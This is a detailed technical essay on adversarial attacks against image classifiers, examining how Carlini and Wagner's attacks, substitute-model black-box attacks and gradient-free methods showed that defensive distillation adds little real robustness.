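Carlini and Wagner add that distillation magnifies this weakness because it makes the logits T times larger, but size alone cannot explain this. Multiplying all the logits by 100 multiplies α and β by 100 and every pair's score, −α · β, by 10,000. The signs and the ranking stay the same, so JSMA on logits would change exactly the same pixels on network A and network B. If it does much worse on a distilled network, the distilled logits must differ from ordinary ones in more than size. The note gives no separate success rate for this version of the attack and no measurement that would identify the difference.

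### The modified attack

Carlini and Wagner made three changes to JSMA:

- They went back to differentiating the softmax outputs, but divided the logits by T first.
- They ranked candidates by α − β instead of −α · β.
- They searched over single pixels instead of pairs.

With F̂ for the softmax of the divided logits, each step picks the pixel p with the largest value of

2 ∂F̂_t/∂x_p − Σ_j ∂F̂_j/∂x_p

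where t is the target class and the sum runs over all classes. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their derivatives add up to zero and the second term vanishes. The attack simply picks the pixel that most increases the target's probability.

The division by T therefore accounts for most of the attack's success. On softmax outputs β equals −α, so the old score is α² and the new one is 2α, and both rank candidates with a positive α in the same order. Carlini and Wagner report slightly better results with the new score. One possible reason is that the old rule stops when no candidate has a positive α, while the new one still picks the pixel with the highest α.

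Searching single pixels also works as well as searching pairs. The estimated effects of two pixels on the target class's probability add up, so the best pair is the two best single pixels. JSMA needed pairs when it used the logits because few single pixels met both of its conditions. The new search is also much faster, since an MNIST image has 306,936 pairs of pixels but only 784 single pixels.

The modified attack reached its target class in 96.4% of cases against the network distilled at T = 100, changing an average of 36.4 pixels, or about 4.6% of the image. (Carlini and Wagner give 4.7% because they counted 768 pixels instead of 784.) Papernot and colleagues had measured a success rate of 0.45% at the same temperature. Carlini and Wagner also confirmed that the attack worked at other training temperatures between 1 and 100.

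Carlini and Wagner then ran the modified attack on their ordinary network, where it succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. By these figures, the distilled network looks easier to attack than the ordinary one, though they warn that the comparison is "not an entirely fair" one because they had adapted the attack to distilled networks.

The original JSMA results support this caution. On an undefended MNIST network, unmodified JSMA had succeeded in 97.1% of attempts and changed 32 pixels on average, so the modified attack is probably the weaker of the two on ordinary networks. The divisor may be part of the reason. Dividing an ordinary network's logits by 100 would make all ten probabilities nearly equal, so the attack would compare the target's logit with the plain average of all the logits, giving unlikely classes as much weight as likely ones. Carlini and Wagner do not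 state in the note which divisor they used for the ordinary network. With the better attack for each network, the success rates are 97.1% with 32 pixels changed for the ordinary network and 96.4% with 36.4 pixels changed for the distilled one. These results come from different implementations, so the small difference means little, but they rule out a large benefit from distillation against this kind of attack.

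Papernot and colleagues had written that they could not see how an attacker would exploit knowledge of the defence. Dividing the logits by a constant turned out to be enough, and an attacker with the weights can estimate a suitable constant from the size of the logits. Carlini and Wagner concluded that an attack may fail for superficial reasons, so they asked designers of defences to work out why an existing attack fails and to look for an argument that it cannot be adapted to succeed.

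### The same effect in later models

Saturated outputs have since misled testers of other models. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) ran PGD on a CIFAR-10 model trained to be robust. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log F_y for the correct class y, and this gradient vanishes as F_y approaches 1. On the unmodified model, almost every entry of the gradient was zero, so PGD was ineffective. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by 10, 100 or 1,000, the same attack gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

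They also proposed a loss that does not depend on the scale at all:

−(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

where z_(1) and z_(3) are the highest and third-highest logits. Any factor that multiplies all the logits appears above and below the line and cancels. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) describes an attack that achieves the same independence by working with the gradients of differences between logits.

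Sometimes the logits need enlarging instead. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a form of adversarial training that gives some training images more weight than others. Multiplying the model's logits by 10 gave PGD stronger gradients.

In *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) isolated the effect of temperature on a text classifier. They trained a language model to classify film reviews, then changed only the temperature of its softmax. Setting the temperature far below 1 has the same effect on the outputs as enlarging the logits. The model's accuracy on clean reviews stayed at 88.96%, because temperature doesn't change which class scores highest. Its accuracy rose from 17.82% to 54.35% under an attack that replaces words, and from 20.11% to 65.60% under an attack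 that alters individual characters.

The weights were identical before and after, so the model had not become more robust. These attacks failed more often because they search for edits that lower the model's confidence, which now barely changed. Most of the apparent gain disappeared when the attacker set the temperature back to a sensible value. The original distillation tests lacked a similar control and did not separate the effect of the temperature from that of the soft labels.

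Raina and colleagues also found that training at a higher temperature, without distillation, gave a real improvement in robustness to attacks unseen in training. A higher training temperature may therefore make text classifiers somewhat more robust, but testers can measure the gain only after correcting the scale of the outputs.

*Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes using the effect deliberately as a defence. It multiplies the logits by a random positive number, so the scores fluctuate while the predicted class stays the same. The method is meant to stop black-box attackers who can see only the output scores. An attacker with access to the weights could leave out the random factor.

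### CLEVER, a robustness score based on gradients

A robustness measure that did not rely on attacks would avoid the problem of attacks that fail for superficial reasons. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed such a measure, CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It estimates a lower bound on the distance from an input to the nearest adversarial example.

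Suppose the network assigns an image x₀ to class c, and let g(x) = z_c(x) − z_j(x) be the lead of class c over some other class j. The network cannot switch to j until g has fallen to zero. If the gradient of g has a norm of at most L everywhere near x₀, a change δ can lower g by at most L‖δ‖, so the network does not switch to j as long as

‖δ‖ ≤ g(x₀) / L

L is known as the local Lipschitz constant. For an untargeted attack, the bound is the smallest such value over all the other classes.

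With the true L this would be a proof, but nobody can check the gradient at every point around an image with hundreds of pixels, so CLEVER estimates L from samples. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points within a distance of 5 from the image and kept the largest gradient norm in each batch. According to extreme value theory, the maxima of large samples can follow only three families of distributions. They fitted the one with a finite upper end, the reverse Weibull distribution, and used its estimated upper end as L. They capped the score at 5, the radius of the sampled region.

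They computed the score for ordinary and distilled networks and compared it with the distances at which attacks had succeeded. The table gives averages for untargeted attacks on 100 test images per dataset. The attack distances come from Carlini and Wagner's attack for L2 and from a repeated form of FGSM for L∞, whichever did better.

| Network | CLEVER, L2 | Attack, L2 | CLEVER, L∞ | Attack, L∞ |
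|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.721 | 1.500 | 0.057 | 0.288 |
| MNIST, distilled | 0.865 | 1.548 | 0.063 | 0.283 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.072 | 0.195 | 0.002 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.130 | 0.285 | 0.004 | 0.024 |

Distillation raised the L2 score by 20% on MNIST and by 81% on CIFAR-10. Weng and colleagues concluded that it had made the networks more resilient. The attack distances support this conclusion for CIFAR-10, where the L2 distance rose by 46%, but they hardly changed on MNIST.

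Even if the scores are reliable, they are not enough to establish that distillation increased the average minimum perturbation, which should lie between the score and the attack distance. For MNIST, that range is 0.721 to 1.500 on the ordinary network and 0.865 to 1.548 on the distilled one. These ranges overlap almost completely, and the CIFAR-10 ranges overlap too, so the average minimum could be the same on both networks even if the distilled network has a higher lower bound.

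Goodfellow objected in April 2018 that CLEVER only estimates a bound rather than proving one, and that gradient masking can inflate its score just as it defeats attacks. His counterexample puts a staircase function in front of a vulnerable network, rounding each pixel to one of 255 levels. The rounding barely affects the network's behavior, but the staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the gradient is zero at every randomly sampled point. CLEVER then estimates the Lipschitz constant L as zero, and the score rises to its cap.

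The theory behind CLEVER excludes functions with jumps, so Goodfellow replaced each jump with a steep ramp. The function then meets the theory's conditions, and if the ramps are narrow enough, random sampling will still almost certainly miss them. The ramps could take up only a tiny fraction of each step, because CLEVER samples about 400 million pixel values for an MNIST image at Weng and colleagues' settings.

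His other, more practical argument is that CLEVER cannot detect when units inside a network have saturated so far that the computer rounds their gradients to zero, as happens with the softmax in a distilled network. A user who gets a high score therefore cannot tell whether the model is robust or the estimate has failed.

In October 2018 most of the same researchers replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) that the score uses the logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. This answers the objection as far as rescaling is concerned, because multiplying the logits by 100 multiplies both g(x₀) and L by 100 and leaves the score the same. Larger logits alone therefore cannot explain the higher scores of distilled networks.

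For staircases and similar input transformations, they recommended computing gradients as if the transformation returned its input unchanged. They tested this on a large image classifier, first with the colour depth of its inputs reduced from 8 bits to 3 and then with JPEG compression instead. For a randomly chosen target class, the average CLEVER score fell from 0.356 to 0.262 with reduced colour depth and to 0.278 with JPEG compression, so the masking did not inflate the score. They added that CLEVER is meant for designers who know how their own network works.

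With that last condition, the reply concedes much of Goodfellow's point. He had already accepted that a user who knows about a staircase can remove it, and he was concerned about masking that the user has not noticed. The reply tested only known transformations and no distilled networks. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) agreed with Goodfellow and described the CLEVER score as only a statistical approximation of a lower bound. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) also presents CLEVER as a way to estimate the Lipschitz constant from sampled gradients.

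The original tables contained evidence that the estimates could be too high. A true lower bound cannot exceed a distance at which an attack has succeeded. On Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the L2 score exceeded that distance for between 15% and 25% of images, depending on the target class. On a small CIFAR-10 network with one hidden layer, the average score for the easiest target was 0.599, but Carlini and Wagner's attack needed a distance of only 0.262. On an MNIST network whose hidden units had a capped output, the score for the least likely target was 3.312, while the attack distance was 2.349. Such units have a gradient of zero once they reach the cap, so this may be an example of the saturation that Goodfellow described. For the distilled networks, every average score was below the corresponding attack distances.

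## Carlini and Wagner's three minimum-change attacks

The modified JSMA found adversarial examples for distilled networks, but a greedy search gives only a rough idea of how close such examples are to the original images. In August 2016 Carlini and Wagner released three new attacks, one each for L0, L2 and L∞ distance. The attacks search for the smallest change that makes a network assign an image to a chosen class. If distillation makes a network more robust, they should need larger changes to fool a distilled network than an ordinary one.

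### The search as an optimisation problem

For an image x and a target class t, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

minimise D(x, x + δ) such that C(x + δ) = t and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here D is the distance, C is the class that the network outputs, and the last condition keeps every pixel within its valid range. Gradient methods cannot deal with the condition C(x + δ) = t directly, because the output class jumps from one value to another and has no slope to follow. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a loss f that is at most zero exactly when the target class wins, and added this loss to the distance:

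minimise D(x, x + δ) + c · f(x + δ) such that x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The positive constant c sets the weight of the loss relative to the distance. For a suitable c, the two problems have the same solution.

They tried seven losses and settled on the difference between logits:

f(x′) = max( max_{i≠t} z_i(x′) − z_t(x′), −κ )

Suppose the attacker wants the network to classify a 3 as an 8, and the logits are 9 for "3", 4 for "8" and lower for everything else. The loss is then 9 − 4 = 5. With κ = 0, the loss reaches zero once the logit for "8" equals the highest other logit. Raising it further gains nothing, so the search concentrates on making the change smaller. With κ = 20, the loss keeps falling until the logit for "8" is 20 above the highest other logit. This more confident misclassification requires a larger change, but it can be worthwhile when the example also has to fool a second network.

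The loss uses logits, so a saturated softmax does not affect it. The scale of the logits does not matter either. If distillation multiplied every logit by 100, the loss with κ = 0 would also be 100 times as large, and dividing c by 100 would restore the original problem. The attack already searches for a good value of c, so the attacker does not need to know the distillation temperature.

To keep the pixels valid, Carlini and Wagner introduced a new variable w_i for each pixel:

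x_i + δ_i = ½ (tanh(w_i) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the altered pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever the value of w_i. The attack can then adjust w freely with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. A simpler method is to clip the pixels back into range after every step, but this can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. If the attack instead clips inside the loss, a pixel that drifts far out of range has a gradient of zero and can get stuck there. With the logit-difference loss, the choice of method mattered little. Clipping after every step gave slightly smaller changes than tanh for random targets and for the hardest targets.

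The value of c matters more. If it is too small, the distance outweighs the loss and the image barely changes. If it is too large, the first steps go in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest, and distance has little effect on them. On MNIST the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, while above 1 it always succeeded but made larger changes than necessary. The attack therefore uses binary search to find the smallest c that works. When comparing losses, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c per attack and ran Adam for 10,000 steps on each. In 70% of cases, the smallest working c gave a change within 5% of the smallest change they found with any c, and in 98% it was within 30%.

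### Why cross-entropy does worse

Earlier attacks had mostly used the cross-entropy loss, which for a target class t is −log F_t. Carlini and Wagner compared the seven losses on 1,000 random MNIST attacks. Cross-entropy and the logit difference both reached the target every time. For random targets, the average change was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit difference. These are probably squared L2 distances, because the main results for the same kind of attack give a distance of 1.76, whose square is about 3.1. If so, the changes made with cross-entropy were about 12% larger in L2 distance than those made with the logit difference.

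Losses based directly on the probabilities were less reliable. For example, the loss max(0.5 − F_t, 0) reached a random target in only 55% of attempts. Cross-entropy was the worst only among the losses that always succeeded, although Carlini and Wagner call it the worst of all seven.

Their explanation starts from the straight line between an image and its adversarial example. Along this line the target's logit rises almost linearly, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of each dataset. The target's probability therefore follows an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at first and then steep. In a two-class case where the target's logit is 20 below the other class's, its probability rises by about 0.000000002 per unit of logit difference. When the two logits are equal, it rises by 0.25 per unit, more than 100 million times as fast. A constant c large enough to move the search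 at the start is far too large near the boundary between the classes, and the search overshoots. The logit difference has roughly the same slope along the whole line, so a single c works throughout.

This accounts well for losses such as max(0.5 − F_t, 0). Carlini and Wagner say that it also holds for cross-entropy, but the logarithm largely removes the flat stretch. In the two-class case, the slope of −log F_t with respect to the logit difference has magnitude 1 − F_t, which is close to 1 when the target's probability is tiny. The August 2016 version of their paper gave a different reason, which fits cross-entropy better. Cross-entropy keeps falling after the image is classified as the target, so the search can lower the total by changing the image more than it needs to. It is also somewhat unclear which loss the experiment used, because the final paper's formula for targeted cross-entropy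 has the wrong sign, apparently left over from the untargeted version.

Szegedy and colleagues' L-BFGS attack, which used cross-entropy loss, made no progress on distilled networks because the computed gradients rounded to zero. DeepFool, an untargeted attack that treats the network as locally linear and steps towards the nearest class boundary, failed for the same reason. L-BFGS worked again when the attacker either used the logit difference as the loss or divided the logits by T, but dividing the logits did not make FGSM work.

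### Attacks on the number of pixels and the largest change

The optimisation above gives the L2 attack directly. The L0 distance is harder to minimise because it has no useful gradient: a pixel counts as changed whether it moves by 0.01 or by 1. Carlini and Wagner therefore used the L2 attack repeatedly on a shrinking set of pixels:

1. All pixels may change at first, and the L2 attack finds an adversarial example.
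2. For each pixel, the attack multiplies the size of its change by the gradient of the loss at that pixel. The product estimates how much the pixel contributed to lowering the loss.
3. The attack resets the pixel that contributed least to its original value and freezes it there.
4. The L2 attack runs again on the remaining pixels, starting from the previous solution. When it can no longer reach the target, the last successful image is the result.

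Suppose one pixel has changed by 0.5 and the loss shifts by 0.02 per unit of change, while another has changed by 0.1 and the loss shifts by 1 per unit. Their contributions are 0.01 and 0.1, so the attack freezes the first pixel, even though it changed more. Freezing the pixels with the smallest changes would be simpler, but it left 1.5 times as many pixels altered.

JSMA works in the opposite direction, adding changed pixels and never revising them. The L0 attack is also greedy, since it never unfreezes a pixel, but it recalculates the values of all the remaining pixels in every round.

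The L∞ distance causes a different difficulty. It depends only on the largest change, so a penalty on it pushes down just one pixel at a time. If two pixels have changed by 0.5 and 0.499, the penalty reduces the larger change while the loss pushes the smaller one up. A step later they have swapped places, and the search can go back and forth like this without getting anywhere. The L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold τ:

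minimise c · f(x + δ) + Σ_i max(|δ_i| − τ, 0)

The threshold τ starts at 1. Whenever all the changes fall below τ, the attack multiplies it by 0.9 and continues from the current solution. The attack stops when it can no longer bring every change under the threshold. Reaching a largest change of 0.16 takes about 17 reductions, and reaching 0.013 takes about 41.

For both attacks, c starts very low and doubles after each failure until the attack succeeds or c passes a fixed limit.

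Carlini and Wagner first tested their attacks on ordinary networks. For random targets, the L0 attack changed an average of 16 pixels on MNIST and 13 on CIFAR-10, compared with 45 and 58 for the better version of JSMA on each dataset. For the easiest targets on CIFAR-10, the L2 attack's average distance was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. For random targets, the L∞ attack's average distances of 0.16 on MNIST and 0.013 on CIFAR-10 were only slightly better than the 0.19 and 0.014 of a repeated FGSM. Single-step FGSM reached only about half of the random targets. The L0 improvement matters most for distillation because Papernot and colleagues had based their case for the defence on that distance.

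### Ordinary and distilled networks compared

To test distillation, Carlini and Wagner trained networks with the architectures and training settings of the original experiments and again distilled them at T = 100. Their ordinary networks reached 99.5% accuracy on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, close to the original figures. All three attacks succeeded every time against the distilled networks, on both datasets and for every kind of target. The table gives the average distances, which for L0 are the number of pixels changed.

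| Distance | Target | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Easiest | 8.5 | 10 | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| L0 | Random | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L0 | Hardest | 33 | 36 | 24 | 29 |
| L2 | Easiest | 1.36 | 1.7 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| L2 | Random | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L2 | Hardest | 2.60 | 2.9 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| L∞ | Easiest | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.0092 | 0.002 |
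| L∞ | Random | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |
| L∞ | Hardest | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.019 | 0.038 |

These attacks succeeded 100% of the time with no limit on the size of the change, whereas Papernot and colleagues had measured a 0.45% success rate with a limit of 112 pixels. The missing limit makes the 100% less dramatic than it sounds, but it cannot explain the difference. The L0 attack on the distilled MNIST network changed 19 pixels on average, so at most about 17% of attempts can have changed more than 112, since otherwise the average would be higher. The attack would therefore have succeeded at least 83% of the time within the old limit.

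The easiest-target figures can also be compared with Papernot and colleagues' average minimum perturbation, which also used the easiest of nine targets for each image. Distillation had seemed to raise this average on MNIST by 790% when measured with JSMA, but the increase was 18%, from 8.5 pixels to 10, when measured with the L0 attack.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "has added almost no value", with the L0 and L2 attacks doing slightly worse than they did without distillation and the L∞ attack about equally well. This is a fair summary of the MNIST results, where the distance to a random target rose by 19% in L0, 25% in L2 and 13% in L∞, and of the L0 result on CIFAR-10, where it rose by 15%. But it understates the increases on CIFAR-10 in L2 and L∞, which were 82% and 77%.

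Even after an increase of about 80%, the changes are hard to see. On an ordinary 8-bit image with brightness levels from 0 to 255, an L∞ distance of 0.013 is about 3 levels and 0.023 is about 6. An L2 distance of 0.60, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, changes each one by less than 3 levels. Distillation therefore does not stop an attacker who wants to go unnoticed. Still, the CIFAR-10 result shows a real difference in measured robustness, which "almost no value" understates. In the August 2016 version, Carlini and Wagner had written more cautiously that distillation "does add some value".

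One entry in the table is almost certainly a misprint. For the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the L∞ distance is listed as falling from 0.0092 to 0.002 with distillation, while every other distance in the table rose. If none of an image's 3,072 values changes by more than 0.002, the L2 distance cannot exceed 0.002 × √3072, or about 0.11. But the L2 attack, which searches for the smallest such distance, needed 0.36 on average. An L2 distance of 0.36 requires a largest change of at least 0.0065, so the correct entry is probably between 0.0065 and 0.023, the L∞ distance for random targets.

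### Distance at different temperatures

Papernot and colleagues had found that higher temperatures steadily reduced the success of JSMA. Carlini and Wagner repeated this test on MNIST, training networks at temperatures from 1 to 100. Their version of JSMA also succeeded less often as the temperature rose. With the L2 attack, however, the average distance to a random target had almost no correlation with temperature (−0.05). They took this as clear evidence that a higher temperature makes attacks fail more often without making the network more robust.

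Later measurements support this conclusion for MNIST but not for CIFAR-10. *EAD* (Chen, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) tested the L2 attack on eleven distilled networks for each dataset, using 1,000 correctly classified images. The search tried 9 values of c with 1,000 steps for each, which was shorter than the search in Carlini and Wagner's comparison of losses. The attack succeeded at least 99.5% of the time at every temperature. The table gives average L2 distances for random targets at some of the temperatures.

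| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 1.972 | 0.392 |
| T = 1 | 1.938 | 0.358 |
| T = 10 | 2.183 | 0.445 |
| T = 20 | 2.111 | 0.534 |
| T = 50 | 2.111 | 0.559 |
| T = 70 | 1.961 | 0.571 |
| T = 100 | 2.300 | 0.614 |

On MNIST the distances rise and fall irregularly, and the network distilled at T = 70 is hardly more robust than the one distilled at T = 1. On CIFAR-10 they rise almost steadily, with more than two thirds of the increase coming by T = 20. Across the eleven temperatures, the correlation between temperature and distance is about 0.46 for MNIST and 0.85 for CIFAR-10. With only eleven networks, a correlation of 0.46 could easily be chance, so it does not contradict Carlini and Wagner's −0.05. The CIFAR-10 trend is much harder to explain by chance. Carlini and Wagner's test on MNIST alone could not support their general statement about temperature.

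The networks distilled at T = 1 were slightly less robust than the undistilled ones on both datasets. Soft labels alone therefore brought no gain, and the improvement on CIFAR-10 appeared only at higher temperatures. Similarly, Raina and colleagues later found that text classifiers became somewhat more robust when trained at a high temperature without distillation. Chen and colleagues' comparison did not include a teacher trained at a high temperature, so it cannot show whether temperature would have had the same effect on CIFAR-10 without soft labels.

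Chen and colleagues also introduced an attack of their own, the elastic-net attack, which extends the L2 attack by a second penalty:

minimise c · f(x + δ) + β ‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² such that x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The new term contains the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixels. It favors leaving most pixels unchanged, and with β = 0 the problem is the same as in the L2 attack. The tanh substitution did not work well here because raising β barely affected the result. Chen and colleagues instead took ordinary gradient steps, then reset pixel changes smaller than β to zero and shrank larger ones by β.

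The elastic-net attack also broke distilled networks at every temperature. Under a fourth distance measure, L1, distillation again increased the size of the adversarial changes more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. When the attack selected the examples with the smallest L1 distance, the average distance for random targets on MNIST rose 31%, from 14.1 on the ordinary network to 18.4 on the one distilled at T = 100. On CIFAR-10 it rose 62%, from 6.1 to 9.8.

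### How much of the gain is real

All these distances are upper bounds, so a larger one can mean a more robust network or an attack that did less well. Results from Weng and colleagues, who tested the L2 attack on their own networks while evaluating CLEVER, contain evidence of both. For random targets, distillation raised the average L2 distance from 2.005 to 2.240 on MNIST (12%) and from 0.372 to 0.624 on CIFAR-10 (68%). Carlini and Wagner had also measured a rise of more than half on CIFAR-10, as had Chen and colleagues. The three results are not fully independent, because Chen and three of his co-authors also worked on CLEVER.

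On CIFAR-10, for the least likely class, usually a hard target, the L2 attack needed an average distance of 0.836 on the ordinary network and 2.065 on the distilled one. Surprisingly, a repeated FGSM reached the same targets on the distilled network with an average L2 distance of only 1.540, even though it is designed to keep the L∞ distance small. The L2 attack had therefore missed much closer adversarial examples. On the ordinary network, it did better than the repeated FGSM, which needed 1.067. With the better attack for each network, distillation increases the average distance by 84% rather than 147%, and a stronger attack might reduce this gain further.

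Distillation also slowed the repeated FGSM. Weng and colleagues needed 50 steps to reach every target on their other networks, but 250 on the distilled CIFAR-10 network and 500 on the distilled MNIST network. A small, fixed number of steps would have made both distilled networks look more robust than they were.

On very small networks, researchers can check the attack's distances against exact minimums. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* found the two close on average, and *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) reports a similar result for an MNIST network with 20 neurons per layer. Carlini and Wagner's attack needed an average L∞ distance of 0.0806 on that network, compared with an exact minimum of 0.0777. Neither paper's comparison involved a distilled network, and the least-likely-class results suggest that the attack can do much worse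 on distilled networks.

*Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* also presents a way to prove lower bounds for larger networks. These networks consist of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Within a given distance of an image, some units are always on, some are always off, and the rest could be either. The method encloses each uncertain unit's output between two straight lines and carries these limits through the layers to find the smallest lead the image's class could have over another class. If this lead is positive, no image within that distance can make the other class win. A binary search then finds the largest distance for which the proof works.

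Enlarged logits cannot inflate such a bound, because the proof depends only on whether the lead is positive. The bounds still rose with distillation, which is evidence of a modest real gain but not proof, because even on small networks they were only a third to a half of the exact minimum. Adversarial training raised the bounds much more. It also did better against Chen and colleagues' attacks on MNIST. After they retrained an ordinary network with just 9,000 added adversarial examples, made from 1,000 training images, the L2 attack's average distance for random targets rose from 1.97 to 2.47. None of their eleven distilled MNIST networks exceeded 2.30.

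## Attacks that do not use the distilled network's gradients

An attacker can recover usable gradients by dividing the logits by the temperature or computing the loss directly from the logits, but can also attack without the distilled network's gradients. The temperature does not affect the predicted class, so an attack that uses only predicted classes works the same way at any temperature. If such an attack needs larger input changes on a distilled network than on an ordinary one, a saturated softmax cannot be the reason. These attacks therefore help determine how much of the gain on CIFAR-10 is real.

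### Training a substitute from queries

In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) attacked classifiers that they could only query. Four of the five researchers who had proposed defensive distillation took part. Their attacker submits images and receives the predicted class of each, without probabilities, and knows neither the network's architecture nor its training data. From these answers the attacker trains a separate network, the substitute:

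1. The attacker collects a small set of suitable images, for instance 100 handwritten digits, and chooses an architecture that suits the task.
2. The attacker submits the images to the target network and records the predicted classes.
3. The substitute trains from scratch on the images and these classes.
4. The attacker makes a new image from each existing one: x_new = x + λ · sign(∂F_c(x)/∂x). Here F_c is the substitute's output for the class c that the target gave to x, and λ is a step size, usually 0.1.
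5. The attacker adds the new images to the set, which doubles it, and goes back to step 2.

The substitute's output changes quickly in the direction chosen in step 4, so Papernot and colleagues expected the target's answers there to be the most useful for copying its class boundaries. Six rounds turned 100 images into 6,400. The substitute then classified 81.2% of MNIST test images correctly, which is poor for this dataset, but the attacker only needs class boundaries similar enough to the target's for adversarial examples to transfer. Finally, the attacker runs an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute, using FGSM or JSMA.

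The main test used a digit classifier that the company MetaMind had trained on its own servers. Its accuracy was 94.97%, and the attackers did not know its design. At ε = 0.3, FGSM fooled the substitute on 85.04% of the test images, and MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of those examples, or about 72% of the whole test set. Papernot and colleagues then repeated the attack, starting from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. FGSM fooled the resulting, weaker substitute on only 54.04% of the images, but 83.08% of those examples transferred, almost the same share as before.

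These are large changes. Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack, with full access to an ordinary network, needed an average change of only 0.16 to reach a random target class. At ε = 0.1, 14.86% of the examples from the first substitute transferred to MetaMind's classifier.

FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so it makes the same change to an image for any two networks whose gradients have the same signs. Papernot and colleagues tested how closely substitutes' gradient signs matched those of a target whose gradients they could compute. For each pixel, they counted how often both gradients were positive and compared this with the number expected if the two networks were unrelated. The chi-square statistic, which grows with the difference between the two counts, was 596 for a pair of random sign patterns and between 61,403 and 88,813 for the substitutes. The agreement was strongest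 in the middle of the image, where the digits are.

An attacker can use a substitute's gradients in place of the ones that distillation hides. The distilled network's output still changes faster in some directions than in others, even where the computer rounds the rates of change to zero. A substitute with similar class boundaries gives the attacker an estimate of those directions. The target doesn't need to have gradients. In a preliminary experiment, a target that gave each image the class of the most similar MNIST training image misclassified 27.3% of the examples made for a substitute at ε = 0.25 and 56.7% at ε = 0.5.

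The final version of Papernot and colleagues' paper, published in 2017 as *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, includes a test on distilled networks. The February 2016 version had no such test. In that version, Papernot and colleagues put defences outside the paper's scope and mentioned distillation only as one of several that could apply. A follow-up from May 2016, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, also had no such test, on the grounds that the attackers had no access to the targeted models and so could not distil them.

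Papernot and colleagues distilled MNIST networks at temperatures of 5, 10 and 100. The networks resisted FGSM when it used their own gradients, but FGSM examples made for a substitute model fooled them at every temperature. The success rates appear only as curves in a graph, but they show that the networks had adversarial examples that the direct attack had missed.

*Transferability in Machine Learning* describes training a substitute as a form of knowledge transfer, the family of techniques that includes distillation. The attacker in effect distils the defended network again, but with hard labels and an ordinary temperature. Nothing in this training enlarges the substitute's logits, so its gradients remain usable.

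Carlini and Wagner could not explain why FGSM still failed on a distilled network after they had divided its logits by T. This result suggests a possible reason. The distilled network misclassifies FGSM examples made on a substitute, so a single large step can be enough, but its own gradient at the original image may point in a less useful direction. If so, distilled networks differ from ordinary ones in more than the size of their logits. However, the two experiments had different goals. Carlini and Wagner wanted a particular wrong class, which FGSM often fails to reach even on ordinary networks, while any wrong class counted as a success for the substitute attack.

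### Transferring high-confidence examples

Carlini and Wagner also proposed a transfer test that requires no queries during the attack. The tester trains an ordinary network for the same task, makes adversarial examples for it, and checks whether the distilled network also misclassifies them. The constant κ in their attack sets how far the target class's logit must exceed all the others. A larger κ pushes each example further past the ordinary network's class boundary.

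With κ = 0, an adversarial example lies just beyond the decision boundary. A second network's boundary is slightly different, so that network may still classify the same image correctly. This happens even without a defence, and most of the examples that Szegedy and colleagues made for one small MNIST network failed to fool another. A tester who used only such examples could mistake an ordinary difference between networks for the effect of a defence.

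Raising κ moves the examples further into the wrong class and makes them more likely to fool a second network. κ applies to the ordinary network's logits, so the size of the distilled network's logits does not affect the attack. Carlini and Wagner found that these high-confidence examples transferred to distilled networks, which gave them a second way to break the defence. They argued that anyone proposing a defence must show that it breaks transferability, because otherwise an attacker can work on an undefended network and use the results against the defended one.

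This requirement is sensible, but a transfer rate is hard to interpret without the size of the changes. The changes grow as κ rises, and large enough changes would mislead even a very robust network. A low transfer rate is also weak evidence of robustness, because the defended network may have adversarial examples of its own that other networks classify correctly. Transfer tests can therefore show that a white-box attack has failed, but they measure poorly how far an image is from the nearest class boundary.

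### The Boundary Attack

Measuring that distance without gradients requires an attack on the distilled network itself. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) introduced one in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*. Their Boundary Attack uses nothing but the predicted class. Most attacks begin at the original image and move away from it until the class changes. This one begins with an image that the network already misclassifies, however different it looks, and moves towards the original:

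1. The attack fills an image with random pixel values and draws again until the network outputs a wrong class. If the attacker wants one particular wrong class, the attack begins with a real image of that class.
2. It takes a short step in a random direction, adjusted so that the distance to the original image stays the same.
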